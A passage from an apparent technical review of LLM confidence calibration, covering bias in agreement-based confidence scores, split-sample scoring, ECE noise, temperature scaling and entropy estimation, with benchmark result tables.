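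The same thing happens with any set of answers. Call the answer with the highest true probability the favourite. Its share of the sample is right on average. If the favourite comes out on top, the agreement score equals that share. If another answer happens to come out on top, the score is higher than the favourite's share. The average score must therefore be at least the favourite's true probability $c^*$:

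$$\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\max_k \frac{n_k}{n}\Bigr] \;\ge\; \max_k \mathbb{E}\Bigl[\frac{n_k}{n}\Bigr] = c^*$$

The problem is that the same count determines both which answer to report and how much confidence to assign to it. Wang and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value.

The bias grows when there are more answers to choose from. If a model guesses evenly among four options, each has a true share of 0.25, but the agreement score averages 0.50 with five samples. The bias disappears when the model always gives the same answer, because no other answer can then be the most frequent by chance.

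### Choosing on one half and scoring on the other

Dividing the sampled answers into two groups removes the bias. The chosen answer is the most frequent one in the first group, and the confidence is that answer's share of the second group. Because the second group is not used to choose the answer, this share is an unbiased estimate of the chosen answer's true probability.

This split-sample score has a bias of its own, in the other direction. The first group sometimes picks an answer that isn't the favourite, and any such answer has a lower true probability than the favourite. On average, the score therefore comes out at or below $c^*$. For two possible answers and an even split, the averages are:

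| Total answers sampled | Agreement score, true shares 0.5 and 0.5 | Split-sample score, same shares | Agreement score, true shares 0.7 and 0.3 | Split-sample score, same shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 10 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.63 |
| 50 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.69 |

When the two answers are equally likely, splitting removes the bias, because it doesn't matter which one the first group picks. When their probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3, splitting makes the bias larger at every budget in the table. With ten samples, the ordinary score is too high by 0.01 and the split-sample score is too low by 0.07. Splitting also leaves only half of the samples for choosing an answer and half for scoring it. With five samples, the less likely answer is chosen 16% of the time, compared with 10% with all ten.

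Wang and colleagues derive approximate formulas for both biases. Let $\Delta$ be the difference between the true probabilities of the two most likely answers, $p$ their sum, and $n$ the number of answers used to choose. The lead in units of its sampling error is $m = \Delta/\sqrt{p/n}$. Then

$$\text{bias of the agreement score} \approx \sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\,\bigl[\varphi(m) - m\,\Phi(-m)\bigr]$$

$$\text{bias of the split-sample score} \approx -\sqrt{\frac{p}{n}}\;m\,\Phi(-m)$$

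where $\varphi$ is the height of the standard bell curve and $\Phi(-m)$ is the area under it to the left of $-m$. For two tied answers, $m$ is 0 and the first bias is about $0.4/\sqrt{n}$, which shrinks as slowly as the standard error. If one answer has a clear lead, both biases shrink much faster than that, because a rival almost never wins.

The two biases are equally large when $m$ is about 0.61. If ten samples are used to choose the most frequent answer and only two answers are possible, this corresponds to true shares of about 0.6 and 0.4. The split-sample score is closer to $c^*$ only when the true shares are more nearly equal than that.

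This matters for calibration tests because a lower ECE is easy to mistake for a more accurate one. Suppose the favourites' true probabilities average 0.60, accuracy is 0.50 and the model is overconfident at every level, so the true ECE is 0.10. An agreement score that averages 0.62 gives an ECE of 0.12, and a split-sample score that averages 0.55 gives 0.05. The split-sample ECE is lower but further from the true value. Lowering an overconfident model's scores lowers its ECE, whether or not sampling had inflated them. For an underconfident model, the agreement score's upward bias lowers the ECE and hides part of the error.

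### Fifteen pairs of model and benchmark

Wang and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, a preview of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the non-reasoning version of xAI's Grok 4.20, and Mistral Large. The questions came from SimpleQA, from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has expert-level questions from many subjects, and from PopQA, which asks about little-known people, places and works. Each model answered each question 50 times.

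The agreement score used all 50 answers. For the split-sample score, the researchers divided the same 50 answers at random into halves of 25, repeated this ten times and averaged the results. They also had the models state their confidence with each answer and averaged those numbers. This table gives the ECE of all three scores, with ten bins of equal width:

| Benchmark | Model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, agreement score | ECE, split-sample score |
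|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | GPT-5.4 | 4,315 | 0.336 | 0.515 | 0.198 | 0.179 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4,290 | 0.482 | 0.203 | 0.353 | 0.345 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 4,288 | 0.609 | 0.377 | 0.181 | 0.172 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 4,169 | 0.229 | 0.606 | 0.365 | 0.349 |
| | Mistral Large | 4,324 | 0.260 | 0.602 | 0.522 | 0.512 |
| HLE | GPT-5.4 | 2,128 | 0.101 | 0.680 | 0.470 | 0.452 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 1,486 | 0.205 | 0.456 | 0.457 | 0.440 |
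| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2,111 | 0.151 | 0.792 | 0.536 | 0.523 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 2,005 | 0.069 | 0.732 | 0.598 | 0.584 |
| | Mistral Large | 2,128 | 0.053 | 0.814 | 0.687 | 0.675 |
| PopQA | GPT-5.4 | 1,997 | 0.399 | 0.376 | 0.272 | 0.261 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 499 | 0.505 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.389 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1,993 | 0.508 | 0.459 | 0.313 | 0.307 |
| | Grok 4.20 | 1,896 | 0.409 | 0.431 | 0.313 | 0.302 |
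| | Mistral Large | 2,000 | 0.389 | 0.472 | 0.480 | 0.474 |

Splitting the sample lowered ECE by 0.006 to 0.020, while the ECE values in the table range from 0.17 to 0.69. One score is too high on average and the other too low, so the average true probability of the most frequent answers should lie between them. With 50 answers, choosing the most frequent one can therefore explain at most about 0.02 of any ECE value in the table, and the rest is due to the models or the labels.

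Faulty labels can't explain much of the gap between agreement and accuracy on SimpleQA either. Wei and colleagues had a third person answer 1,000 of the questions, examined every mismatch and estimated that about 3% of the questions were faulty, for instance because they were ambiguous or reputable sources disagreed. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, later built a cleaned set of 1,000 questions because the original had incorrect labels and other problems. Even if all of that 3% had wrongly counted against Claude Opus 4.6, correcting them would raise its accuracy only from 0.482 to 0.512, still 0.32 below its mean agreement of 0.835.

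More accurate models were not always better calibrated. On SimpleQA, GPT-5.4 got fewer questions right than Claude Opus 4.6 but had a much lower ECE, because its answers varied more. GPT-5.4's mean agreement was at most 0.53, since ECE is at least the difference between mean confidence and accuracy. Every model had its highest ECE on HLE, where the models got between 5% and 21% of questions right but still often gave the same answer repeatedly. All five had gone through post-training, which tends to make a model's answers agree more than its accuracy justifies.

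Comparisons between models need some care because the rows don't cover the same questions. The table includes only questions for which grouping and grading both worked, which left 499 PopQA questions for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 2,000 for the others. GPT-5.4 also grouped the answers of all five models, including its own, so any systematic grouping mistakes could favour or penalise particular models.

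The HLE figures also differ from those on the benchmark's official leaderboard. Scale AI, which runs the leaderboard, reports root-mean-square calibration error based on stated confidence and does not measure agreement. This metric squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy, so it gives large gaps more weight than ECE does.

### Noise from a limited number of questions

ECE has a second upward bias, which comes from the limited number of questions. Suppose a model is perfectly calibrated on a bin of 100 questions with a confidence of 0.5. It will rarely get exactly 50 right, and ECE counts a gap in either direction as an error. The average gap is 0.04, although the true gap is zero. For the same reason, when two equally likely answers are sampled 100 times, the larger share averages 0.54.

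A perfectly calibrated model whose questions are spread evenly over ten bins would still have an ECE of about 0.015 with 4,300 questions, 0.03 with 1,000 and 0.045 with 500. Sampling more answers per question doesn't reduce this noise, so a test needs many questions as well as many answers.

In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) studied the problem with simulated data, for which they knew the true calibration error. They gave a perfectly calibrated model the confidence scores typical of an image classifier and drew 200 examples at a time. Ordinary ECE with 15 bins systematically overestimated the calibration error by a large amount.

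The bias is worst for perfectly calibrated models. When a model's confidence is far from its accuracy, chance no longer changes the direction of the gap. If the bin above had a confidence of 0.9 and a true accuracy of 0.5, the measured gap would sometimes be 0.36 and sometimes 0.43, but it would average 0.40, so this bias does not inflate the large errors in the table. It does affect tests of well-calibrated models, such as the base models with a calibration error of 0.02.

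Using many narrow bins leaves few questions in each, which adds noise, while using a few wide bins lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel, which makes the error look too small. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) proves that the measured ECE overestimates, on average, the error that remains after binning. It can be higher or lower than the error before binning. Roelofs and colleagues found that the best number of bins grows with the number of questions, and that bins holding equal numbers of questions gave less biased results than bins of equal width. One of their methods adds bins as long as accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.

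Berta, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *V-ECE*, avoid bins and use a remedy much like the split-sample score. They fit a correction on some of the questions to predict whether the model is overconfident or underconfident at each confidence level, then measure the gap in the predicted direction on the remaining questions. If the model is calibrated, the predicted direction is right only by luck, and positive and negative gaps average out to zero. The estimate is too low on average whenever the correction gets some directions wrong. They also prove that no unbiased estimator exists, even in the simplest case.

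Wang and colleagues used a bootstrap to check their own results for noise. A bootstrap draws a new set of questions from the original set at random, with some questions appearing several times and others not at all, and repeats the calculation. The spread over 1,000 repetitions shows how much a result depends on the particular questions. Three results came out of it:

- Splitting lowered mean confidence in all 15 pairs, and every 95% interval excluded zero. For Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA, the reduction was 0.0074, with an interval from 0.0067 to 0.0081.
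- It lowered ECE by a clearly positive amount in 11 pairs. The four exceptions were all on PopQA, where this analysis used only the 466 questions that all five models had in common.
- On questions where the two leading answers were within 0.14 of each other, it lowered ECE by about 0.05 in most pairs. The result was clearly positive in 11 of the 14 pairs with enough such questions.

The first result is weaker evidence than it seems, because it follows from arithmetic. In any split, the chosen answer's share of the first half is at least as large as that of the answer that leads among all 50. Over all possible splits, the leading answer's share of the first half averages the agreement score, so the chosen answer's share averages at least that much. No answer's share of the full 50 exceeds the agreement score, so the chosen answer's share of the second half must average the agreement score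 or less. The split-sample score would therefore be no higher than the agreement score for any model, apart from small deviations because the study used ten splits rather than all of them. For models this overconfident, a lower score nearly always means a lower ECE.

The size of the difference is a better test of the theory. At a lead of about 0.09, the formulas predict that the two ECE values differ by 0.047, and the observed differences on the three benchmarks were between 0.053 and 0.055. At leads of about 0.2, the predictions were slightly too high. On close questions, the difference shrank slightly faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of answers $n$ grew.

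A bootstrap over questions does not account for mistakes in the answers, groups or labels, because it reuses the same 50 answers, with the same groups and labels, in all 1,000 repetitions.

### Where stated confidence did better

The split-sample score had the lowest ECE of the three in 12 of the 15 pairs. Stated confidence had the lowest in the other three: Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA and PopQA, and Mistral Large on PopQA. Its margins were 0.14 and 0.11 for Claude but only 0.001 for Mistral, which is far too small to mean anything. Claude's stated confidence also had a lower ECE than its ordinary agreement score on HLE, but only by 0.001.

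Wang and colleagues attribute these cases to high agreement combined with low accuracy. When agreement exceeds accuracy by as much as it does for Claude, a lower stated confidence is bound to be closer to the accuracy. They suggest that the stated confidences were close only by chance, and that a user who relied on them alone would have no outside reference for detecting miscalibration. The second point is doubtful, because the outside reference in the study is the set of correctness labels, which can be used to detect miscalibration in stated confidence just as well as in agreement scores.

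Independent evidence also suggests that Claude Opus 4.6 states its confidence unusually well. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models to state their confidence on 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions, three times each. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. Claude used the full range of confidence values, and the answers it gave higher values were more often right. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367, while random guessing with a stated confidence of 25% would have scored 0.188. Flash-Lite's stated values clustered near 25% or between 80% and 100%. Claude Opus 4.6 also had the best-calibrated stated confidence of the five models on all three benchmarks in the study by Wang and colleagues.

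The comparison was also somewhat unfair to stated confidence. When the program could not read a confidence value in an answer, Wang and colleagues counted it as 100%. If this happened in 10% of a model's answers and the others averaged 70%, its mean stated confidence would rise to 73%. This raises ECE for models that were already overconfident. ffrench-Constant and colleagues were more lenient and replaced each refusal or unreadable reply with a random answer at 25% confidence. They kept these replies in the evaluation because a model that refuses the hardest questions would otherwise look better calibrated than it is.

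Stated confidence can be obtained from a single answer, whereas the agreement scores in the table required 50. But the study also averaged the stated values over 50 answers, so it doesn't show how good a single stated value would be.

### Errors that come with high agreement

The averages for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA imply that its wrong answers were mostly ones it gave repeatedly. Suppose all of its right answers, which make up 48.2% of the questions, had perfect agreement. The remaining 51.8% must then have had an average agreement of 0.68 to bring the overall mean to 0.835. If the right answers had less than perfect agreement, the wrong ones must have had more than 0.68.

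*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) counts wrong answers with high agreement on finance questions, measuring agreement across altered versions of each question. Of all wrong answers, 60% had an agreement of at least 0.80, a common threshold for accepting an answer automatically. In 78% of those cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to every version. These cases made up nearly half of all its errors.

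Repeated errors can also persist when the prompt changes. In the data that Ding analysed, several course participants had often run the same question, each with their own prompts. Count an error as confident if agreement is at least 0.8 but at most 30% of the answers are correct. For 28% of the GPQA Diamond questions, gpt-4.1 made a confident error for every participant who ran the question. For the smaller gpt-4.1-mini without step-by-step reasoning, the figure was between 11% and 15%.

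Sampling more answers doesn't correct these errors. As the sample grows, the accuracy of a majority vote approaches the share of questions on which the model's most probable answer is right. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) calls this limit the modal ceiling.

On some questions, voting is less accurate than taking a single answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer with probability 0.3, one particular wrong answer with probability 0.5, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. A single answer is right 30% of the time, but a vote among 64 answers is right only about 3% of the time. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) compares a vote among 64 answers with a single answer on hard science questions, and finds that voting is less accurate on most problems for the small models tested. Two signals computed from a few samples could not identify the problems on which voting would lower accuracy.

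A different model can catch some of these errors. Tan and colleagues trained one classifier on the first model's activations and another on the activations of a second model as it read the first model's answer, then combined the two. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5 7B on science questions, the classifier trained on Qwen's own activations had an AUROC of 0.825. Adding a 3-billion-parameter second model raised this to between 0.836 and 0.845, and adding Llama 3.1 70B instead raised it to 0.879. The method needs labelled answers and access to the second model's activations, but it can work with a closed first model if it leaves out that model's classifier.

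Asking a second model helps more when the two models make different mistakes. Tan and colleagues found little overlap between the mistakes of Qwen and Llama. Ding found that GPT models and the two smaller of three Claude models shared more mistakes than chance would produce, and often chose the same wrong option. Multiple-choice questions may explain part of the difference, because every model has the same few wrong options to choose from.

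### Newer models

All five models in the table date from early 2026 or before, and the companies have since released stronger ones. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an entry in the research group Epoch AI's model database, gives the release date as 5 February 2026. The model ranked second of 156 on Epoch's capability index at the time and later fell to 42nd of 248. The researchers requested whichever version of Mistral Large was the latest, so repeating the test today could involve a different model.

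Accuracy on these benchmarks has risen a lot. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 53% on HLE, even though it refused 9% of the questions. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 20.5% in the test by Wang and colleagues, under different conditions. At 53% accuracy, an overconfident model's ECE can be at most 0.47, which is about what Claude Opus 4.6 had on HLE. Whether a newer model has a lower ECE depends on how often it repeats its wrong answers, which accuracy doesn't measure.

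Ding measured this for one direct successor, Claude Opus 4.7, with ten answers to each of 48 questions. Mean agreement was 0.94, accuracy was 0.58 and ECE was 0.35, almost the same as for Claude Opus 4.6 on SimpleQA. With so few questions, the accuracy is uncertain by about ±0.14, but even at the upper end the model would be overconfident by more than 0.2. Choosing the most frequent answer can have added little to this overconfidence, because when agreement is so high, a different answer rarely becomes the most frequent by chance.

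## Calibration and ranking with five to twenty-five answers

Raising the temperature, unlike sampling more answers, makes an overconfident model less confident because it spreads the answers over more meanings. Lamb and colleagues tested whether one well-chosen temperature can make confidence match accuracy. They also varied the number of answers per question from 5 to 25 and measured both calibration and ranking.

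The researchers tested instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Ministral 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Each model answered 2,000 test questions from each of three datasets. The models answered TriviaQA and Natural Questions (NQ) from memory, while the SQuAD questions came with a passage containing the answer. In the main experiment, which the researchers ran four times, they sampled ten answers per question.

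### Fitting one temperature

The method, temperature scaling, is an old way to correct overconfident classifiers. It needs a set of questions with reference answers, separate from the test questions. For each question, the program computes the probability that the model gives to every token of the reference answer. It then adjusts the temperature $\tau$ to minimize the cross-entropy loss on these tokens, without changing the model's weights.

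Suppose every answer is a single token, and the model's top answer has a raw score of 3 while the only alternative has a raw score of 0. At temperature 1, the top answer has a probability of 0.95. If it is correct on only 80% of such questions, the average loss is 0.65 nats. Raising the temperature to 2.16 lowers the top answer's probability to 0.80 and the average loss to its minimum of 0.50 nats. In ten sampled answers, the top answer would then appear about eight times instead of nine or ten.

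Real answers have several tokens and many wordings, so the link to confidence is looser. The temperature is fitted to the exact text of the reference answer, so the shares of the meaning classes are not guaranteed to match accuracy afterwards. A new temperature can also change which answer is most frequent. Suppose a model chooses at a single token between one wording for Melbourne, with probability 0.6, and two for Sydney, with probabilities 0.25 and 0.15. At temperature 2, Melbourne's probability falls to 0.47 and Sydney's total rises from 0.40 to 0.53. Temperature scaling can therefore change AUROC, unlike an order-preserving correction of the finished scores.

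The researchers also tried a second loss, selective smoothing, which rewards the model for spreading its probability evenly wherever its top token is wrong. For each model, dataset and confidence measure, they chose between the two losses by Brier score on 2,000 further questions. The resulting temperatures ranged from 1.00 to 2.41.

### Seven ways to score a meaning class

There is no agreed way to turn ten answers into a probability for each meaning, so Lamb and colleagues compared seven. The first two compute the class probabilities used in the two versions of semantic entropy. One counts the answers in each class, and the other weights each answer by its likelihood $\ell$, the geometric mean of its token probabilities.

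Of the ten answers about the Australian parliament, seven were Melbourne, two were Sydney and one was Adelaide. Suppose $\ell$ is 0.8 for each Melbourne answer, 0.6 for each Sydney answer and 0.3 for Adelaide. The class totals are 5.6, 1.2 and 0.3, so Melbourne gets 5.6/7.1, or 0.79, instead of 0.70. This version counts an answer's likelihood twice, because likely answers also turn up more often in the sample.

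The other five measures combine the same ingredients differently, and each one divides its class scores by their total:

| Measure | Score of a class before dividing by the total | Confidence in Melbourne |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | Number of answers | 0.70 |
| Likelihood | Sum of $\ell$ | 0.79 |
| Mean likelihood | Average of $\ell$ | 0.47 |
| Bayesian | Share of answers × product of $\ell$ | 0.59 |
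| Tempered Bayesian | Bayesian score to the power $1/\alpha$ (here $\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.78 |
| Gibbs | Share of answers × (product of $\ell$) to the power $\alpha$ (here $\alpha = 0.5$) | 0.65 |
| Internal consistency | Sum of $\ell$ × $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the $\ell$ values within the class | 0.47 |

The model's final answer is the class with the highest score, so two measures can pick different answers and have different accuracies. The mean ignores how many answers a class has, so a single fluent answer can score higher than seven matching ones. The product in the Bayesian measure shrinks with every answer added to a class, which penalises large classes. Among classes of the same size, the internal consistency measure favours those whose answers have different likelihoods, because entropy is highest when the likelihoods are equal. The paper says that the measure penalises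 such classes.

These differences mattered little at the usual temperatures. For Llama on NQ, the correlations between the measures were above 0.9 at both fixed temperatures but as low as 0.65 at the fitted temperatures. Overall, how the researchers adjusted the model had a larger effect than the choice of measure.

### Calibration and ranking before and after

The comparison included two more flexible corrections. Platt scaling multiplies and shifts the raw score of every token in the vocabulary by its own constants. Adaptive temperature scaling adds a small network that predicts a separate temperature for each position in the text. This table gives the calibration error of the counting measure, using bins with equal numbers of questions. The temperatures are labelled as in the paper:

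| Dataset | Model | Fixed at 1.0 | Fixed at 0.5 | Fitted (temperature) | Platt | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | Llama | 0.184 | 0.070 | 0.049 (1.26) | 0.078 | 0.084 |
| | Qwen | 0.308 | 0.165 | 0.080 (1.80) | 0.170 | 0.204 |
| | Ministral | 0.175 | 0.062 | 0.064 (1.18) | 0.109 | 0.152 |
| NQ | Llama | 0.356 | 0.158 | 0.057 (2.00) | 0.168 | 0.149 |
| | Qwen | 0.487 | 0.319 | 0.155 (2.41) | 0.314 | 0.315 |
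| | Ministral | 0.300 | 0.087 | 0.055 (1.70) | 0.112 | 0.139 |
| SQuAD | Llama | 0.047 | 0.042 | 0.049 (1.38) | 0.043 | 0.054 |
| | Qwen | 0.051 | 0.050 | 0.058 (1.75) | 0.050 | 0.056 |
| | Ministral | 0.060 | 0.081 | 0.104 (1.09) | 0.090 | 0.112 |

On the two datasets without passages, the fitted temperature gave the lowest error in five of six cases and almost tied for lowest in the sixth. It reduced the error on NQ by a large amount, although Qwen's error was still 0.155. The remaining errors of about 0.05 may be mostly noise, since even a perfectly calibrated model can show an error of that size with ten answers.

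The labels on the two fixed temperatures, 0.5 and 1.0, may be swapped. If a model is overconfident at 1.0, lowering the temperature to 0.5 should make its calibration worse, yet the errors in the 0.5 column are far lower. For Ministral on TriviaQA, five of the seven measures had a fitted temperature of exactly 1.00, and four of those five had a calibration error within 0.001 of that in the 0.5 column. If the labels are swapped, fitting still helps on TriviaQA and NQ, but the gain over plain sampling at temperature 1 is smaller than the labels suggest. For Llama on NQ, fitting would reduce the error from 0.158 to 0.057, rather than from 0.356 to 0.057.

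On SQuAD, fitting made calibration slightly worse for Llama and Qwen and clearly worse for Ministral. Given the passage, the models answered about 95% of the questions correctly and were already nearly calibrated before fitting. Fitting probably made calibration worse because it corrects overconfidence in the exact wording, which a model can have even when its confidence in the meaning is about right.

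The grading was also lenient. The program compared up to four answers from the winning class with the reference, mainly by matching text, and counted the class as right if any of them matched. This tends to raise measured accuracy and can make a model look less overconfident.

Fitting usually improved the ranking too. Compared with the setting labelled 0.5, it raised the likelihood measure's AUROC on NQ from 0.741 to 0.810 for Llama, from 0.747 to 0.799 for Qwen and from 0.780 to 0.798 for Ministral. The counting measure gained less on NQ, and for Ministral its AUROC fell from 0.748 to 0.728.

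Fitting also improved semantic entropy, especially when the researchers graded the most confident class instead of a separate low-temperature answer. For Qwen on SQuAD, fitting raised the AUROC of the counting version from 0.666 to 0.780 when they graded the most confident class, and from 0.653 to 0.707 when they graded the low-temperature answer.

Lamb and colleagues argue that a single temperature works better because it cannot overfit. The adaptive method reached a training loss near zero, probably by fitting common filler words and punctuation, but did poorly on the test. This explanation is less convincing for Platt scaling, whose results barely differ from the 0.5 column in most rows. Its learning rate was a tenth of the single temperature's, so training may have changed it too little.

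### From five answers to twenty-five

With Llama on NQ, AUROC stayed almost the same as the number of sampled answers increased from 5 to 25. Calibration error fell, though the gains began to level off after about ten answers. At every sample size, the fitted temperature did better than the fixed ones, mainly in calibration.

Why would noise hurt one measure and spare the other? AUROC changes only when noise ties or reverses the order of two questions, whereas calibration error depends on the values themselves. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model gives a particular answer with probability 0.9 on half of the questions and 0.5 on the other half. With five samples each, the observed shares put an easy question ahead of a hard one about 92% of the time, counting ties as half. But the shares themselves are often wrong by 0.1 or 0.2. Over the whole test, the results are:

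| Answers per question | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 25 | 0.74 | 0.06 |
| Unlimited | 0.74 | 0 |

With ten sampled answers, AUROC is almost as high as it can get, but the calibration error is still well above zero. For an overconfident model, choosing the most frequent answer adds an upward bias, which also shrinks as more answers are sampled.

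The ranking holds up in this example because the model answers easy questions much more consistently than hard ones, which will not be true everywhere. Suppose a model repeats the same answer 99% of the time on questions it gets right and 95% of the time on questions it gets wrong. Five samples are unanimous for most questions of both kinds, and AUROC is only 0.59. It rises to 0.66 with ten answers and 0.78 with 25. A strong model that rarely varies its answers could have this problem.

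One model on one dataset therefore can't establish that five answers are enough for ranking. Llama got only about 42% of the NQ questions right, so its answers probably varied a lot between questions. Calibration also won't always stop improving at ten answers. The curve flattens sooner when the model's own error is large compared with the sampling noise. A model whose confidence is off by 0.35 will gain little beyond a few answers, while a nearly calibrated one will keep improving for longer.

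### Two other tests of sample size

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested eleven models on nine datasets of mathematics, multi-step questions, planning and family relations. They sampled 40 answers per question at temperature 0.4 and took a majority vote. Besides the agreement score, they used two other scores:

$$\text{lead} = \frac{n_1 - n_2}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{entropy score} = 1 - \frac{H}{\ln k}$$

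where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the counts of the two most frequent answers, $H$ is the entropy of the observed shares and $k$ is the number of different answers. The Melbourne sample has an agreement score of 0.70, a lead of 0.50 and an entropy score of 0.27. Like semantic entropy, the lead can tell a close race between two answers from a clear win with the same agreement score.

Which score had the best (lowest) Brier score depended on the model's training. The three versions of Olmo 7B show the pattern:

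| Version of Olmo 7B | Agreement | Lead | Entropy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.240 |
| Instruction-tuned | 0.239 | 0.246 | 0.250 |
| Instruction-tuned, then trained on human preferences | 0.268 | 0.259 | 0.253 |

Overconfidence may explain this. The lead cannot exceed the agreement score, so it is closer to the actual accuracy when agreement is too high and further from it when agreement is about right. If so, the lead is a crude correction for overconfidence that needs no labels and happens to suit some models.

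Lyu and colleagues tested the effect of sample size using GPT-3.5-turbo with written reasoning on four datasets, repeating each measurement five times. The Brier score improved sharply over the first few answers and usually levelled off after 15 to 20. The exception was the planning dataset, SayCan, which may have been too easy. Lyu and colleagues conclude that three to five answers already give much more reliable confidence than one, but a single answer is a weak baseline because its agreement score is always 1.

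Simple arithmetic predicts most of this curve. Take a group of questions on which a given answer has a true share of $c$ and is right a fraction $a$ of the time. If the observed share in $n$ samples serves as the confidence, the expected Brier score is

$$(c-a)^2 + a(1-a) + \frac{c(1-c)}{n}$$

The first term is the model's miscalibration, and the second comes from the labels being 0 or 1. Only the third, the noise term, depends on the number of answers. It is 80% smaller with five answers than with one, 90% smaller with ten and 95% smaller with twenty. The curve must therefore flatten somewhere around ten or twenty answers on almost any dataset, even if the model is badly miscalibrated. The formula leaves out the fact that a majority vote also gets more accurate with more answers. Neither study used a fixed rule for when its curve levels off, so the difference between "about ten" and "15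 to 20" means little.

The second term can hide the effect of the sample. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) suggests comparing confidence with the model's expected accuracy on a question instead of with the label of one answer. Expected accuracy is the share of answers that would be right over endless runs. If a model gets a question right in 70% of runs, a confidence of 0.7 has an expected Brier score of 0.21 against a single graded answer, but 0 against expected accuracy. Using expected accuracy makes noise in a confidence score easier to see. However, estimating it requires grading many answers to each question.

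Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *SeSE*, looked only at ranking because they don't treat their score as a probability of being correct. The score uses degrees of entailment between answers and groups similar answers into a hierarchy. For short answers, averaged over four models and five datasets, the gains from adding samples diminished from about five, though ten could still help. This agrees with the result for Llama on NQ and covers more models and datasets. It doesn't fully carry over to agreement scores, because counting matching answers leaves many ties with five answers, whereas degrees of entailment can still give many different values.

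For long answers, where the method scores each factual claim separately, Zhao and colleagues got the best results with nine or ten samples and slightly worse results with more. They suggest that the additional samples add irrelevant content.

### Labelled data and new kinds of question

Temperature scaling needs questions with reference answers, both to fit the temperature and to choose the settings. Lamb and colleagues used about 60,000 questions per dataset for fitting and 2,000 more for the settings. Because the temperature is a single number, far fewer questions would probably be enough to fit it. They describe the method as practical with a small set, but they didn't test how small it can be. Fitting also requires the model's token probabilities. A user who sees only text could try several temperatures on labelled questions and keep the one with the best Brier score, but would have to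 draw new samples at each temperature.

The greater difficulty is that the right temperature depends on the questions. For the counting measure, Llama's fitted temperature was 1.26 on TriviaQA and 2.00 on NQ, although both contain short factual questions. If a user fitted the temperature on TriviaQA and then received questions like those in NQ, the model would probably still be overconfident, and the user could not detect this without new labels. The researchers refitted the temperature for every dataset, which they defend as normal practice when adapting a model to a new task. They did not report how a temperature fitted on one dataset performs on another.

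Correcting the finished scores instead of the temperature has the same problem. In *UMPIRE*, Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) measure uncertainty in models that also take images, audio or video. Without labels, they rescale their scores to run from 0 to 1 and describe the result as an uncalibrated proxy for the probability of error. This gives the most uncertain question a score of 1 even if the model answers every question correctly. When a small labelled set is available, they recommend fitting a curve that converts scores into probabilities. The accuracy of that curve, too, depends on how well the labelled questions match the ones users ask later.

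## Entropy estimates when some meanings have not been sampled

The corrections in the previous section require questions with known answers. Semantic entropy has another error that researchers can reduce without known answers, because it comes only from the sample size. The plug-in estimate gives unseen meanings a probability of zero, so the estimated entropy is too low on average. McCabe and colleagues measured this error for language models and proposed a correction, and McCabe and Huang (2026) proposed another in *SENECA*. Both methods estimate entropy much more accurately, but they improve the detection of wrong answers far less.

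### Why the plug-in estimate is too low

Suppose a model answers Melbourne half the time and Sydney the other half, so its true entropy is 0.69 nats. With two sampled answers, the plug-in estimate is 0.69 if they differ and 0 if they match, which averages 0.35. The average rises to 0.58 with five answers and 0.64 with ten. It stays below the true entropy for any finite number of answers, because uneven samples give lower estimates and no sample gives a higher one.

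A sample of n answers contains at most n meanings, so the plug-in estimate of entropy cannot exceed ln n. This limit is 1.61 nats with five answers and 2.30 nats with ten. A model that chooses evenly among 50 meanings has an entropy of 3.91 nats, which the estimate cannot reach with ten answers.

A meaning doesn't have to be very rare to go unseen. If a model's answers have five possible meanings, with probabilities in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/5, the least likely meaning has a probability of 0.09 and is missing from 40% of samples of ten answers. On average, a sample of ten misses one of the five meanings.

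*Estimating the Entropy of Linguistic Distributions* (Arora, Meister and Cotterell, 2022) derives the approximate size of the bias. The observed share of a meaning with probability $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)/n$. The function $-p \ln p$ curves downwards, with a second derivative of $-1/p$, so this noise lowers its average by about half the variance divided by $p$, or $(1-p)/(2n)$. Adding this up over all $K$ possible meanings gives

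$$\text{bias} \approx -\frac{K-1}{2n}$$

For the even split between Melbourne and Sydney with ten answers, the formula gives −0.050, and the actual bias is −0.053.

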